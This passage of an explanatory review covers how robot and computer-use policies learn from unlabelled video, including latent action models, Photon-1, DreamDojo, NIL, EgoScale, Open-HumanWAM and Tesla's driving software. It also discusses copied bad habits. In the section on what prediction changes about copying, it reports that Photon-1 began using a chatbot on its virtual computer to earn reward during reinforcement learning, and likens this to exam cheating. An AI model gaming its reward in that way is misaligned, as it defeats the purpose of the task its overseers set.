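How the robot policy used the codes also made little difference. Across five strategies, average success ranged only from 70.0 to 72.1 per cent. One strategy replaced the part of the model that predicts codes with a new part trained to predict robot actions. Another kept predicting codes and translated them into actions, and a third trained on codes and real actions together. Bu and colleagues recommend translating the codes when the second stage has only video.

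### Which quick tests predict robot performance

Testing a design on robot tasks means completing all three training stages, so researchers usually judge the codes with a cheaper measurement. Bu and colleagues checked four of these. Two were probes that read the robot's true actions from the codes, one linear and one a small neural network. The other two measured how much the code helps the decoder to predict the next frame. One of these, MSE gain, is

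(error from copying the current frame − error of the decoder's prediction) / error from copying the current frame

If copying the current frame gives an error of 0.04 and the decoder's prediction gives 0.01, the gain is 0.75. SSIM gain makes the same kind of comparison using the structural similarity between images.

All four measurements tended to rise with success on the robot tasks, but frame prediction was generally more reliable than the probes. None could reliably identify the best design. They became less reliable when the codes differed in size, because a larger code can improve both kinds of score without producing a better policy. Bu and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurements to reject poor designs and robot tests to make the final choice.

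This weakens evidence based on probes alone, including the eightfold improvement that Nikulin and colleagues measured. But frame prediction could also mislead if the footage has busy backgrounds, since a code can score well by representing a passer-by. Bu and colleagues used recordings of robots, so their ranking of the measurements may not hold for web video.

They also tested one design on a real robot arm with four tasks, such as stacking bowls and opening a drawer. Training on codes from 59 million video frames raised the number of successful trials from 259 to 317 out of 400. The model with this training succeeded in 85 per cent of trials after 10,000 steps of robot training, while the model without it reached 76 per cent after 40,000. The comparison model had not trained on those frames in any form, so some of the gain may come from training on more robot footage rather than from the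 codes.

### Training the parts together

In most of these systems, the codes are fixed before the policy starts to learn. Hsu and Stone argue that this can produce codes that are hard to predict from a single frame or hard to translate into precise movements. Their method, ELA, published in November 2026, trains the encoder, policy and translator together:

L = L_frame + L_action + L_align + L_policy

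The terms measure errors in predicting the later frame, the real robot actions where they are known, a shared visual description and the codes. Training the encoder and policy together on this sum doesn't work, because the encoder can reduce the policy's error by giving every transition the same code. The policy would predict that code perfectly, but the translator would learn nothing from it. ELA therefore alternates between updating the encoder with the policy frozen and updating the policy with the encoder frozen. L_align links the two by moving the policy's internal features closer to those of DINOv3, a frozen image model. On a subset of the real-robot tasks, removing this term cut the success rate from 83 to 45 per cent.

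Hsu and Stone tested ELA in simulation with 50 robot demonstrations of each task, but provided action labels for only five. An ordinary policy trained on those five succeeded in 31 per cent of trials. The same type of policy succeeded in 54 per cent with ELA, which could also use the other 45 demonstrations as video.

On the five real kitchen tasks, ELA succeeded in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 48 per cent for the ordinary policy. It did better on every task except opening an oven, where it succeeded 30 per cent of the time and the ordinary policy 35 per cent. The ordinary policy had not used the human videos, so Hsu and Stone also tested Dynamo, which pretrains on both the human and robot videos. Dynamo succeeded in only 38 per cent of trials, which suggests that the extra footage alone does not explain ELA's lead. ELA has not yet been tested on large datasets or on tasks that need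 great dexterity.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WALA*, also let robot actions shape the codes that the policy produces. Their encoder describes changes in visual features and estimated depth over four future frames, which puts less weight on a static background than predicting whole images does. The policy then trains on robot demonstrations and human videos together:

L = m L_action + λ₁ L_code + λ₂ L_change

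The value of m is 1 for a robot demonstration and 0 for a video without actions. The other terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, make the policy's codes resemble the encoder's and predict the visual changes that follow.

With 50 robot demonstrations for each of four real tasks, WALA succeeded in 63.3 per cent of trials. Adding 400 human videos raised this to 74.2 per cent, close to the 75.0 per cent it achieved with 200 robot demonstrations per task and no human videos. The videos were chosen to match the tasks, so 400 random web clips might not help as much.

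In a simulated test, the basic policy succeeded in 54.2 per cent of trials and the full WALA system in 75.2 per cent. Training the policy to predict visual changes, without latent action pretraining, raised success to 67.8 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from this prediction training, and the pretrained codes added a smaller amount.

### Bad habits in code

Latent action models can learn misconduct from video, just as pseudo-labelling can. Rolling past a stop line looks different from stopping, so the two can have different codes, and the policy learns to predict both. The labels used to train the translator do not correct this, because they show which command a code stands for, not whether the driver should have used it.

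Codes may also make bad footage harder to find. A reviewer can search pseudo-labels for a command such as "delete", but has to translate a latent action or watch the video to see what it means. Reinforcement learning might correct misconduct that a model has copied. Schmidt and Jiang expect that when footage mixes people with different goals, training with a reward can bring out the behaviour that earns it. That would help only if the reward penalised the misconduct, and they did not test it on harmful footage.

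WALA's results also suggest that someone who wanted to teach a robot a harmful task might need only video of it, provided that the robot already knew the necessary movements. WALA's policy had no robot demonstrations of putting bread in place, but the robot had already learned similar movements from other tasks. Adding 150 human videos of the task raised its success from 9 to 24 out of 30 trials.

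## Predicting the video first and the action second: Photon-1, DreamDojo and NIL

A latent action model predicts the next frame mainly to obtain useful codes. Other methods make prediction the main goal, training a large model to predict how a video continues and adding the actions afterwards. The first stage needs no action labels, because each frame is the correct answer for a prediction made from the frames before it.

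Some predictors receive only the video so far, while others also receive an action. A formula connects the two:

p(o′ | o) = Σₐ π(a | o) p(o′ | o, a)

Here π(a | o) is how often the people in the footage take action a, and p(o′ | o, a) is the probability that this action leads to the next frame o′. Suppose again that 30 in 100 drivers roll past a stop line. A model that receives only the video should show the car rolling in about 30 of every 100 futures it generates, because its predictions include the drivers' habits. A model that also receives the action, which something else has to choose, should show the car stopping if the driver brakes and rolling if not.

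Researchers use these predictors in three main ways:

- They fine-tune the predictor into a policy, as Induction Labs did with Photon-1.
- They use it as a simulator, in which a robot can compare possible actions or practise. DreamDojo is an example.
- They generate a video of the task and train a controller to follow it, as in NIL.

### Photon-1: from screen video to a policy

Induction Labs reportedly started with an index of 2 billion public videos and narrowed it to about 2 million screen recordings. According to gmagazine, removing redundant frames left 575 million frames at one per second, or about 18 years of video (roughly 160,000 hours). That is more than twice as much as OpenAI's Minecraft footage but a small fraction of what Standard Intelligence collected. At one frame per second, a quick mouse drag can begin and end between two frames, so the footage may show its result but not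 its path.

Photon-1 predicts a compressed version of each frame instead of its pixels. An encoder turns a frame into 960 tokens, each made of eight numbers that can each take five values, which allows 5⁸, or 390,625, different tokens. A frame takes up about 2.2 kilobytes. The encoder processes frames in pairs, so the tokens mostly describe what has changed. Photon-1 learns to predict the next token, much as a language model does.

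Induction Labs then fine-tuned the model on fewer than 35,000 recorded computer tasks to teach it to follow instructions and issue actions. When Photon-1 uses a computer, it first predicts the state of the next frame and then outputs an action to reach it. Finally, the company trained it by reinforcement learning on virtual machines, where programs checked whether each task had succeeded. The gmagazine article gives no figure for the amount of reinforcement learning. The amount of labelled data may also have been substantial. If the recordings averaged two minutes, 35,000 would total almost 1,200 hours.

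On the company's own computer-use benchmark, Photon-1 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, at about a third of the running cost. This result combines the effects of video pretraining, labelled recordings and practice, but two other tests better isolate the effect of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 10,000 simulated billiard games, Photon-1 predicted the balls' movements with an average error of 0.47, compared with 1.44 for a model of the same design without video pretraining and 1.15 for a language model. The company also fine-tuned all three models on checkers games, and Photon-1 chose the best moves. Pretraining on screen video therefore seems to help with tasks other than operating a desktop.

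### Robot policies built from video models

NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* uses the term "world-action model" for a robot policy that starts from a video predictor. A vision-language-action model starts instead from a model that produces text about images. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter world-action model adapted from a model pretrained mostly on video. This world-action model achieved the highest success rate on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. Runway's *Praxis-1* is another recent example, and anyone can download the weights of both models.

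A realistic video prediction may be a poor guide to action. *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that video generators learn to produce convincing pictures, which may not show what caused a movement. If a controller derives its actions directly from predicted frames, errors in the frames become errors in the movement and can accumulate.

Their system, MoLA, passes the predicted frames through three inverse dynamics models, one each for objects, depth and motion. These models produce latent actions, which another network turns into robot commands. MoLA had the highest average success rate in their comparisons on three simulated benchmarks. It still needed robot demonstrations to learn the commands, and Li and colleagues also adapted the video generator to robot footage.

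### DreamDojo: comparing actions before taking one

*DreamDojo* keeps the predictor separate from the policy. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the predictor on 44,711 hours of first-person video, of which 43,827 are crowdsourced recordings of everyday activities. The rest comes from EgoDex, a public collection of videos of people handling objects, and from the researchers' own laboratory.

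Training had three stages:

1. A separate latent action model compressed the change between two frames into 32 numbers. The researchers gave these codes to an existing video generator, Cosmos-Predict2.5, and trained it to predict the human videos.
2. They replaced the layer that receives the codes with one for the robot's real commands, then trained the whole model on robot recordings.
3. They trained a faster copy to reproduce the model's predictions. It generates about 11 frames a second, compared with fewer than 3 for the original.

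Gao and colleagues chose latent actions over existing software that estimates hand positions from video, because that software misses walking and arm movements and works poorly when something hides the hands. The table compares the options by how closely the predictions matched real robot recordings, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. One set of recordings reproduces interactions from the laboratory videos, and the other reproduces those from EgoDex.

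| Pretraining on human video | Laboratory interactions | EgoDex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Without actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| With latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| With measured hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

On the EgoDex interactions, video without actions gave no benefit. Latent actions gave roughly three-quarters of the improvement that measured hand movements did. The differences are small, though, since a gain of 0.39 decibels corresponds to about 9 per cent less squared error.

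To test planning, the researchers had a two-armed robot pack fruit into a bag. Five versions of a policy each proposed an action, and DreamDojo predicted a short video of each result. A separate value model estimated how many time steps remained in the current part of the task. The robot carried out the proposal with the lowest estimate. In one group of policies, planning raised the success rate by 17 per cent over the best single policy and nearly doubled it compared with choosing a proposal at random. The experiment covered ten arrangements of fruit.

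DreamDojo can also test policies without a robot. Across several versions of the fruit-packing policy, success rates in DreamDojo correlated almost perfectly with those on the real robot (r = 0.995). But these rates were often too high, because DreamDojo reproduces subtle failures poorly. If it overestimates all policies equally, it can still show which one is best, but the error matters more when deciding whether a policy is safe enough to use.

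DreamDojo's first stage used no recorded actions, but every later use depended on them. The model needed robot recordings with actions, although Gao and colleagues describe the necessary dataset as small. The policies that proposed actions had also learned from robot demonstrations.

### Turning failed attempts into corrections

A recording of a robot dropping a cup shows what went wrong but not which movement would have worked. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models pretrained on human video to supply the correction. Its method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), helped raise average success from 40 to 81 per cent across seven tasks on two real robots.

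Chen and colleagues began with about a million samples of human video. They obtained the position of the person's wrist and how far the hand had closed, which gave them approximate actions that a robot gripper could share. From these samples they trained three models: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts the result of an action, and a value model that estimates progress. The value model's target is

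V_t = γ^(T−t) r_T

where r_T is 1 if the attempt ends in success at time T and −1 if it ends in failure. The discount γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.99, a moment 100 steps before a success has a value of 0.37, and one 100 steps before a failure has a value of −0.37.

The robot then attempted each task, and people labelled the attempts as successes or failures. DGAC processed the failures as follows:

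1. For each moment in a failed attempt, the program looks for a moment in a successful one with a similar value and a similar appearance. If it finds no close match, it makes no correction.
2. The policy generates several candidate movements. Each blends what the policy would do in the current scene with what it would do in the matching one.
3. The dynamics model predicts where each candidate would lead, and the value model scores the result.
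4. The candidate with the highest score replaces the failed movement in the training data.

The match with a successful attempt matters because without it the policy may propose the same mistake again. Copying the successful movement exactly doesn't work well, since the objects may be in different places. On the five tasks with a mobile robot, exact copying succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for DGAC.

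On those five tasks, success rose from 41.3 to 76.0 per cent after one round of 20 attempts per task and to 85.3 per cent after a second. Chen and colleagues also tried the approach of RISE, an earlier method that lets a policy practise inside a learned model and keeps the attempts with high predicted value. It reached 70.7 per cent with the same models and robot data, so correcting real failures worked better here than generating new attempts.

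Without human video, success reached only 52.0 per cent. The result also depended on about 400 automatic practice attempts over three hours, which exposed the dynamics and value models to the robot's own movements and failures. Without this stage, success fell to 65.3 per cent. The robot improved without expert corrections, as the abstracts say, but a person still guided it through each task 25 times, reset the scene between attempts and judged the outcomes.

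### NIL: following a generated video

A video generator can produce a demonstration that nobody has performed. *NIL* (No-data Imitation Learning), by Albaba, Li and colleagues, used such videos to teach simulated robots to walk, sit, hang from a bar and balance on a board. Despite the method's name, the video generator itself was trained on existing data.

The program first renders the robot in its starting position and removes the background. It gives this picture to a generator with a short description of the task, and the generator produces one video. A policy then practises in a physics simulator, earning a reward at each moment:

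R = S_video + S_mask + P

S_video compares eight-frame clips of the generated video and the simulated robot, using a network trained to recognise actions. S_mask measures the overlap between the robot's outlines in the two videos by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For example, if each outline covers 1,000 pixels and they share 800, the score is 800 / 1,200, or 0.67. P penalises jerky movements, slipping feet, a tilting body and excessive force. The simulator prevents the policy from copying movements that break the laws of physics.

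The table gives walking scores, which reward speed and stability. GAIfO and Behavioral Cloning from Observation (BCO) are described earlier. Like GAIfO, AMP uses a discriminator to reward resemblance to a demonstration. All three used 25 motion-capture recordings, while NIL used one generated video.

| Robot | NIL | AMP | GAIfO | BCO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1, humanoid | 396.1 | 393.5 | 347.8 | 72.0 | 400 |
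| Talos, humanoid | 352.8 | 231.1 | 204.4 | 26.6 | 400 |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | 356.9 | 393.4 | 353.1 | 21.2 | 400 |
| Unitree A1, four-legged | 290.3 | 286.9 | 260.8 | 30.3 | 300 |

NIL also succeeded in every trial of sitting, hanging and balancing, as did a policy trained with a hand-designed reward.

The video's contribution is clearer in the quality of the robot's walk than in its score. When Albaba and colleagues removed both video terms and kept only the penalties, the H1 robot still scored 363.6, but it failed to walk straight and made unnecessarily large leg movements.

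NIL needs no recorded actions, but it needs a simulator with an accurate model of the robot, and the policy has to practise there. All of NIL's experiments took place in simulation. *DreamGen* (2025) instead adds generated video to a robot's training data. The researchers collected demonstrations of a single behaviour, picking up and placing objects, in one environment, and report that the robots could then perform new behaviours in new environments.

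### What prediction changes about copying

A policy that predicts the video first can still copy bad habits, so in this respect the approach is no safer than pseudo-labelling. If the predicted video shows the car rolling past the stop line, a component that finds the action to match will make the real car roll past it too.

Photon-1 is a mild example of a model that may have picked up a habit from video. During reinforcement learning, it began to use a chatbot on its virtual computer to draft documents and answer questions, much as people do. Induction Labs attributes this to what the model had learned from the recordings, but the chatbot also helped it complete tasks and earn rewards. The same behaviour would be cheating in an exam that banned chatbots, though the experiments did not include such a rule.

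By contrast, a model that receives actions can predict the results of actions that the people in the footage rarely took. It can show a robot how to knock over a glass as well as how to avoid doing so. The robot's behaviour then depends heavily on how the system scores the outcomes.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by changing only which candidate movement became the correction. The models, robot data and set of candidates stayed the same. The table gives average success on the five mobile-robot tasks after training.

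| Correction used for training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Candidate with the highest predicted value | 85.3 |
| Candidate chosen by a vision-language model | 64.0 |
| No correction | 62.7 |
| Candidate with the middle value | 57.3 |
| Random candidate | 52.0 |
| Candidate with the lowest value | 48.0 |

Each figure comes from 75 trials, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the large gap between the highest and lowest candidates. When the robot carried out the candidates directly from 30 failed positions, it recovered 19 times with the highest-scoring candidate and only once with the lowest-scoring one. These experiments show that the same predictor can be helpful or useless depending on the choice of goal, but they did not test a harmful goal.

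A goal can also leave out something that matters. DreamDojo's value model scores a prediction by how close the robot is to finishing part of a task. If two movements would finish equally soon but one would crush a piece of fruit at the edge of the table, the score would not necessarily favour the gentler one. This follows from the design, but Gao and colleagues did not test it.

Training footage of bad outcomes can be useful to a predictor, which without it may not predict an accident in time to avoid it. DreamDojo's inflated success rates suggest that a shortage of realistic failures already causes errors. DGAC had a related problem with attempts where the task had become impossible, for instance because an object had moved out of reach. Its checks rejected most of these moments but still created training corrections for 18 per cent of them. Removing every accident from a dataset might therefore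 make a cloned policy safer but a planner worse at predicting danger, though none of these studies tested that trade-off.

Generated demonstrations also contain the generator's own mistakes. Albaba and colleagues compared two versions of Kling, a commercial video generator, on the same walking task. The policy learned a lopsided walk with uneven leg movements from the older version's video, and a more natural walk from the newer version's. The two walks scored similarly, so the copied fault could not be detected from the score alone. This is direct evidence that a policy can copy a flaw in a generated video, though only from one task and one robot.

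The same could happen with conduct. A generator trained on footage of people who lift heavy boxes with bent backs or leave cupboard doors open might include those habits in its demonstrations, even if the written request didn't mention them. The physics simulator would not correct them, because a careless movement can be physically possible. The NIL experiments measured how well the robots moved and did not test for copied habits.

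## Robots trained on footage of people: EgoScale and the first-person datasets

The most direct way to use footage of people is to track their hands and convert the movements into robot commands. The usual alternative is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task. Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that teleoperation data closely matches what the robot can do, but every hour of collection occupies a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only part of the data is useful.

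### How large the collections are

Egocentric video is filmed with a camera on the head or body and needs no robot, but collections differ in what they record besides the picture. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 829 hours of video filmed with a headset that also tracked every joint of both hands. The hand positions serve as approximate actions, so such footage is not strictly action-free. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses ordinary head-camera video, and software estimated the hand positions afterwards. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembles a larger set, about four-fifths of it from internet video with estimated hand positions. *GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does not use hand positions and trains part of its system on the pictures alone.

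| Collection | Hours | Record of movement |
|---|---|---|
| EgoDex | 829 | Tracked during filming |
| Robot recordings in Open-HumanWAM | 14,600 | Logged by the robots |
| GeoLAM's training video | 19,860 | None used |
| EgoScale's training video | 20,854 | Mostly estimated afterwards |
| Open-HumanWAM-50K | 50,000 | Mostly estimated afterwards |
| EgoSuite-Open100K, from the company Lightwheel | 100,000 | Tracked hand positions |
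| HumanNet, including third-person video | 1,000,000 | Estimated afterwards |

These totals overlap, since three of the other collections include video from EgoDex. NVIDIA's Human-1M reportedly holds another million hours, of which the company has released 100,000. Robot datasets are growing too, and Xie and colleagues cite a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. By these figures, the largest collections of human video, including their unusable footage, are about ten times the size of the largest robot dataset.

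### From a web clip to robot commands

Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026), in *Do as I Do*, convert ordinary video, including web clips, into commands for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). The conversion has four steps:

1. One model tracks the person's hand in three dimensions, and another builds a 3D model of the object from a single frame.
2. The program follows the object through the clip. For each frame, it generates several possible positions close to the previous one, keeping the object's shape fixed, and picks one on which many of the candidates agree.
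3. It puts the hand and the object on the same scale.
4. It searches a physics simulator for robot commands that move the object along the same path.

The third step is necessary because separate models reconstruct the hand and the object, and they may disagree about distance. The program trusts the hand model and calculates

object position = hand position + k × (offset from hand to object)

where k is the hand's distance from the camera according to the hand model, divided by its distance in the object's reconstruction. Suppose the two distances are 0.6 metres and 1.2 units. Then k is 0.5, and an object that appears 0.1 units beyond the hand is really 5 centimetres beyond it.

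The fourth step corrects errors that come from directly copying the person's finger positions, which might make the robot's fingers pass through the object or slide off it. The simulator tries many slightly different sequences of commands, favours those that keep the object on its path, and repeats the search with smaller variations.

An existing search method of this kind succeeded on only 25 per cent of 655 movements reconstructed from video. Paliwal and colleagues raised this to 66 per cent by holding the simulated object still at the start while the hand found a grip. They then reached 71 per cent by adding random pushes, which make precarious grips fail, and a penalty for not picking up or putting down the object at the right moment. On clean motion-capture recordings, the same changes raised success only from 72 to 81 per cent, which suggests that the main difficulty was noise in the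 reconstructions.

The standard for success was fairly loose. An attempt passed if the object's average error was less than 10 centimetres in position and about 29 degrees in rotation. That may be close enough for dusting a shelf, but not for writing, which is also among the reconstructed actions.

The process produced 500 human-checked movements, 53 per cent of them from internet video. Paliwal and colleagues ran ten of them on a real robot, including whisking, pouring and hammering, after aligning each starting position by hand. The robot replayed fixed commands, so it could not adjust if the object was in a different place. *DexCast* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work that reconstructs hand and object movements, saying that some of it was tested only in simulation and the rest replayed simulated movements on robots without responding to what the robot saw.

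### Finding the usable footage

Getting an hour of usable demonstrations from existing video can take many hours of footage. Paliwal and colleagues examined 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection that its makers had already filtered for hands touching objects. Only 187 showed a meaningful interaction. Of these, 41 had the hand or object partly out of the picture, 29 showed no activity or cut to another shot, and 34 were unusable for other reasons, such as camera movement. That left 83 usable clips, or 4 per cent of the 2,000. At this rate, one usable hour requires about 24 hours of clips, plus the computing time to reconstruct them.

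In their November 2026 survey, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report what fraction of their video is usable and how much it costs to convert. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether a large video collection is cheaper than a smaller set of robot demonstrations.

A search engine can reduce the waste. *RoboTok* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with one video of a person doing a task and searches for web clips with similar hand movements. It represents each frame by the three coordinates of 21 joints on each hand, or 126 numbers in total. The coordinates are relative to the person's torso, so the same movement gives similar numbers from different camera angles.

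*RoboTok* compares two clips by stretching or compressing their timing until the movements line up as well as possible, so a slow pour can match a quick one. Doing this for every clip on the web would take too long, so *RoboTok* trains a network to summarise each movement in 256 numbers and rank clips in nearly the same order as the full comparison would. The paper reports that this found more relevant demonstrations than existing retrieval methods and made the resulting robot policies more successful.

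### EgoScale: learning to predict hands

In EgoScale, Zheng and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model to predict how a person's wrists and fingers would move next, without reconstructing objects. This is behavioural cloning with estimated human movements in place of robot actions.

Wrist movements need a correction because the camera moves with the head. If the wearer looks to the right, a hand that is resting on the table appears to move left. Software therefore estimates the camera's own movement and removes it. Each wrist position is then measured from where the wrist was at the start of a short sequence:

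ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

W is the position and orientation of the wrist, and W₀⁻¹ undoes the starting position. A second program converts the 21 tracked points on each hand into joint angles for a robot hand. When the researchers left out the finger data and trained on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

Training had three stages. The model first learned from the 20,854 hours of human video. It then trained on recordings of people and robots doing the same 344 kinds of tabletop task, filmed with matching cameras. The recordings comprised about 50 hours of people, with hand positions from trackers and gloves, and only 4 hours of robots. Finally, it trained on teleoperated demonstrations of the task it had to perform, usually 100 of them.

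Zheng and colleagues tested the value of more video by pretraining on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and skipping the second stage. The robot's average score on five tasks rose from 0.30 with the smallest set to 0.71 with the largest. The score gives credit for partly completed tasks, such as picking up a syringe without drawing any liquid. The model's error at predicting human hand movements fell along a nearly perfect line:

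L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

Each doubling of the video lowers the error by about 0.002. The paper defines D as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative squared error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015. The fit uses five points, and Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond them.

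The matched recordings, which the researchers collected from many people under carefully controlled conditions, mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. In one test, the robot had to learn a task from a single robot demonstration plus 100 matched human demonstrations for each object. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. Models trained without the large-scale video, or without the matched recordings, failed.

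Narrow tasks may need no robot demonstrations. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on 30 minutes of human video for each of four tasks, such as watering flowers and restacking cups. It succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials, compared with 51.2 per cent for a different type of policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. Part of the advantage is that people could record more demonstrations in the same time, since each took about 40 seconds, compared with about 60 by teleoperation. The difference in method may also have contributed. The researchers erased the person's arm from the video, drew a gripper in its place, and treated the thumb and index finger as the gripper's two jaws. The glasses that filmed the video also tracked the wearer's hands, so the result does not show that video alone is enough.

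### Open-HumanWAM: 50,000 hours

Ma and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of the effect of adding more human video. They pretrained a world-action model to predict both upcoming frames and hand movements, then trained it on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated two-arm tasks. The table shows its success rate in scenes that differed from those demonstrations.

| Hours of human video | New backgrounds and table surfaces (%) | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height (%) |
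|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 49.1 | 21.5 |
| 5,000 | 62.4 | 32.2 |
| 50,000 | 73.2 | 42.9 |

In scenes like those in the demonstrations, success stayed between 87 and 89 per cent however much video the model was trained on. The video therefore helped the robot mainly with unfamiliar surroundings. It also reduced the need for robot demonstrations. For a simpler version of the model, 5,000 hours of human video and five robot demonstrations per task gave better results on new backgrounds than 50 demonstrations without the video.

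The final model, HumanWAM-Vanilla, also used cameras on the robot's wrists. It succeeded in 92.1 per cent of trials in familiar scenes and 68.9 per cent in changed ones. On RoboDojo, a harder set of simulated tasks, it succeeded in 14.2 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute much of that shortfall to the model's lack of memory and reasoning.

Training on human video also helped a real robot on four tasks, including folding towels and tidying a desk. With a new tablecloth or different lighting, HumanWAM-Vanilla succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, while the same model trained without human video succeeded in one.

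Variety probably matters as much as duration. Ma and colleagues compared sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 hours covering few tasks with sets of the same sizes covering 2,288 tasks. Both series ended with the same 5,000-hour collection. Success rose more steeply in the series that started with few tasks, which they take as evidence for adding variety along with hours. Because both series ended at the same point, the steeper rise also implies that the narrow sets did worse at the start.

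Pretraining on human video even outperformed pretraining on robot recordings. The model succeeded on new backgrounds in 48.2 per cent of trials after 1,000 hours of human video, compared with 45.6 per cent after 5,000 hours of robot recordings. At 100 hours, robot recordings were slightly better. Combining the two sources also helped a related model, HumanWAM-Goal, on 20 real tasks for which it had no demonstrations. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to its 14,600 hours of robot recordings raised success from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent, a useful gain, although most attempts still failed.

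### Can plain video replace tracked hands?

Most of these gains depended on data about how the hands moved. Ma and colleagues pretrained one model to predict only the frames of 1,000 hours of video, and another to also predict hand movements for about half of that footage. At the same point in training, the first model succeeded in 13.0 per cent of trials with new backgrounds and the second in 34.8 per cent. Further training on the frames alone brought almost no improvement.

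GeoLAM is an attempt to get this information from unlabelled video. Like LAPA, it learns latent actions, but it adds a second loss to the usual one for reconstructing the later frame:

L = L_pixel + λ L_geo

The second term requires the code to predict how points in the scene moved in three dimensions and how surfaces turned. An existing vision model estimates these movements from the video, so nobody has to label them. To reduce the effect of camera movement, the program subtracts the median shift across the image. If most of the picture moves 10 pixels left and a hand moves 4 pixels right, the subtraction leaves the hand moving 14 pixels right and the background still.

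The extra loss reduced a probe's error in predicting robot actions from the codes from 0.46 to 0.29. The error with LAPA's codes was 0.97. Bu and colleagues found that probes are an imperfect guide to robot performance, but Xie and colleagues also trained a robot policy using the codes. In real-world trials, it placed a bowl on a plate in 19 of 20 attempts in familiar scenes and 18 of 20 with a new bowl or background. A comparison policy succeeded in 19 and 13, respectively.

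However, only the encoder learned without action labels; the policy needed 100 robot demonstrations for this one task. GeoLAM's policy also reached 92.2 per cent in changed scenes on the simulated benchmark that Ma and colleagues used, but the two results are not comparable. A widely used robot model, π₀.₅, scores 46.0 per cent in one paper and 76.8 per cent in the other, so the test conditions must have differed.

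Neither tracking nor latent actions recover everything a robot needs. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists the weakest points as hand tracking from a moving camera, object reconstruction from short clips, and the scarcity of labels showing where the hand touches the object. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that video also does not record grip force or friction, so a robot can follow a feasible path and still drop the object.

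### Careless hands and unsuitable grips

EgoScale's model could learn careless habits from its training video, just as a driving policy can learn to roll past a stop line. The video shows work in repair shops, food processing and construction, where some workers may toss tools onto a bench or reach past a moving blade.

The filters that Ma and colleagues describe would not remove such clips, because they check only that the hands are visible, the tracking is stable and something is happening. RoboTok ranks clips by the shape of the hand movement, so it could rank a pour that splashes the table as highly as a clean one.

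A robot can also do harm by copying a movement that was safe for the person. Someone picking up an egg feels it begin to slip and adjusts their grip, while a rigid gripper following the same path might crush it. Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that the places where a person touches an object may not suit a robot's hand. Do as I Do reconstructs only the hand and one object, so if the person in the video was reaching round a glass, the reconstruction would leave out the glass.

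The robot demonstrations used in the last stage of training might correct some of these habits, probably most effectively in the scenes they cover. Human video affected HumanWAM most in unfamiliar scenes, so copied habits might be most likely to appear there too.

The success rates above do not measure whether careless handling passes from people to robots, since a robot that handles objects roughly but completes the task still counts as a success. EgoScale's scoring comes closest, because it takes off points for disturbing a deck of cards or folding a shirt messily, but Zheng and colleagues did not trace these faults to the human video. A direct test would pretrain one copy of a model on video of people doing tasks carefully and another on video of the same tasks done carelessly, train both on the same robot demonstrations, and count what each one spills or breaks.

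### The people in the footage

First-person cameras also record bystanders and private places. In EgoScale's large collection, 9.5 per cent of the hours come from homes and 20.1 per cent from retail, with smaller amounts from education and healthcare. Workers who agree to wear a camera cannot consent for the customers it records.

People shown in internet footage have less connection to the datasets made from it. RoboTok's released data consist of hand coordinates from web clips, without faces or rooms. The licence allows only non-commercial research, but it does not show that the people in the clips agreed to help train robots.

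## Copied rule-breaking on the road: Tesla's driving software

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and stays responsible for the car. Its current versions learned to drive largely by imitating people. Tesla's cars record how drivers use the wheel and pedals along with the camera video, so the company doesn't have to infer the drivers' actions. FSD therefore provides evidence about imitation on a very large scale, but not about learning without action labels. It is a useful case because traffic laws define misconduct clearly and ordinary drivers often break them.

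### The same habits in plain road video

A policy could still learn these habits from video without recorded controls. A camera fixed to a car moves with it, so the footage shows whether the car stopped at a line even if nobody logged the brake pedal.

In *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, Strong, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a network called LFG on about 2 million samples of YouTube driving footage without recorded controls. LFG sees only the first few frames of a clip. For those frames and the later ones, it predicts the three-dimensional shape of the scene, the type of object at each pixel, which objects are moving, and the position of the camera. It learns to match the outputs of existing vision models that see the whole clip.

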